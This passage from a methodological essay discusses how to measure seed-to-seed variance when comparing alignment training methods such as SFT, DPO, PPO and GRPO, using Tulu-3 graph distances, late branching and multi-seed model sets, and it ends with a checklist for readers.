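Reruns with different seeds would also show how much agreement to expect. Suppose a run trained on medical advice and a run trained on another subject share three of their top five heads. If two medical runs with different seeds also share three, the subject of the advice makes no visible difference. If the two medical runs share all five, the subject does matter, and sharing only three heads shows a difference between the subjects as well as a similarity.

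### The Tulu-3 models

Developers seldom repeat training runs for large models. Tulu-3 is a public series of models trained from Llama-3.1-8B with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Its developers released a model from each stage, including PPO and GRPO versions of the last. Chen and colleagues compared these models using the same kind of graph they used in their own experiments.

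| Models compared | Distance between graphs |
|---|---|
| Llama base and SFT | 0.331 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.204 |
| DPO and PPO | 0.042 |
| DPO and GRPO | 0.094 |
| PPO and GRPO | 0.097 |

The last row is the closest to a rerun, because both models started from the same DPO model. They are at least as far from each other as either is from that starting point, so the graphs don't distinguish the effect of this stage from variation between runs. The two models also differ in method and recipe, which probably makes the distance between them larger than a change of seed alone would.

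SFT and DPO moved the graph two to three times as far as this reference distance. The SFT effect is probably real, but the reference distance comes from the spread of reinforcement learning runs, and each recipe needs a baseline from its own runs. SFT also came first and started from an untuned model, while reinforcement learning started from a model that had already learned most of the desired behaviour, so we can't tell from the table which method would change the same starting model more.

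### Substitutes for reruns

Late branching restarts training from a saved point near the end, with new seeds for the remaining steps. If the branches cover the last 20% of training, one full run and four extra branches take as much compute as 1.8 full runs, compared with five for full reruns. The branches share all earlier training, so on average their variance can't exceed the full variance between runs, and it may be far smaller. In the BERT experiments of Juneja and colleagues, runs deep inside one group of solutions moved further into it as training continued, so late branches would probably all have stayed in the same group. A difference between methods that is no larger than the spread between branches is therefore unconvincing, but a larger one still has to be checked with full reruns.

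Full reruns are more practical with smaller models. Li's DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters each took less than half an hour. Such runs are useful for checking that seeds work, comparing learning rates and finding a measurement that varies little. But the variation between seeds in a small model isn't a safe baseline for a larger one. In Jordan's experiments, the standard deviation of true accuracy was ten times as large for BERT-large as for BERT-base on the same task.

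Public sets of models with several pretraining seeds, such as the MultiBERTs and the PolyPythias (the Pythia models that Yang and Park used), mean that researchers don't have to pretrain their own. They still have to run each alignment method on each model. One run of each method per model shows whether the gap between methods holds across base models, but researchers need at least two to separate the effect of the base model from that of the alignment seed. The multi-seed Pythia models in these studies have at most 410 million parameters, and models that small may rarely produce the correct answers that GRPO training requires.

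For a series like Tulu-3, the best option may be to rerun a single stage. The starting point of each stage is public, so nobody has to repeat the earlier ones. Mukherjee and colleagues have already trained two DPO runs with different seeds from the Tulu-3 SFT model. Building graphs of those two models would give a distance between DPO reruns at 8 billion parameters without any new training. This would be a better reference than the PPO and GRPO pair, but not an exact one, because their recipe may differ from the original.

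### A checklist for readers

1. Count the training runs of each recipe. Test questions, prompts, layers and features don't add to this number.
2. Look for the spread between runs on the same measurement. If there is none, divide the reported difference by 2.8 and ask whether the standard deviation between runs could be that small.
3. Check whether the researchers repeated any SAE, crosscoder or circuit search on the same model.
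4. Compare the recipes' data, learning rates, training lengths and starting models. Reruns can't remove a difference that is present in every run.
5. When several results agree, find out whether they come from separately trained models and whether the same confound runs through all of them.
6. If the claim is that an effect depends on the model family, look for reruns within each family.
7. If the claim is that two models are alike, ask how alike two reruns would be and whether the models shared a seed.
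8. Limit the conclusion to what varied. One run of each method describes two models, and reruns on one base describe two recipes on that base.
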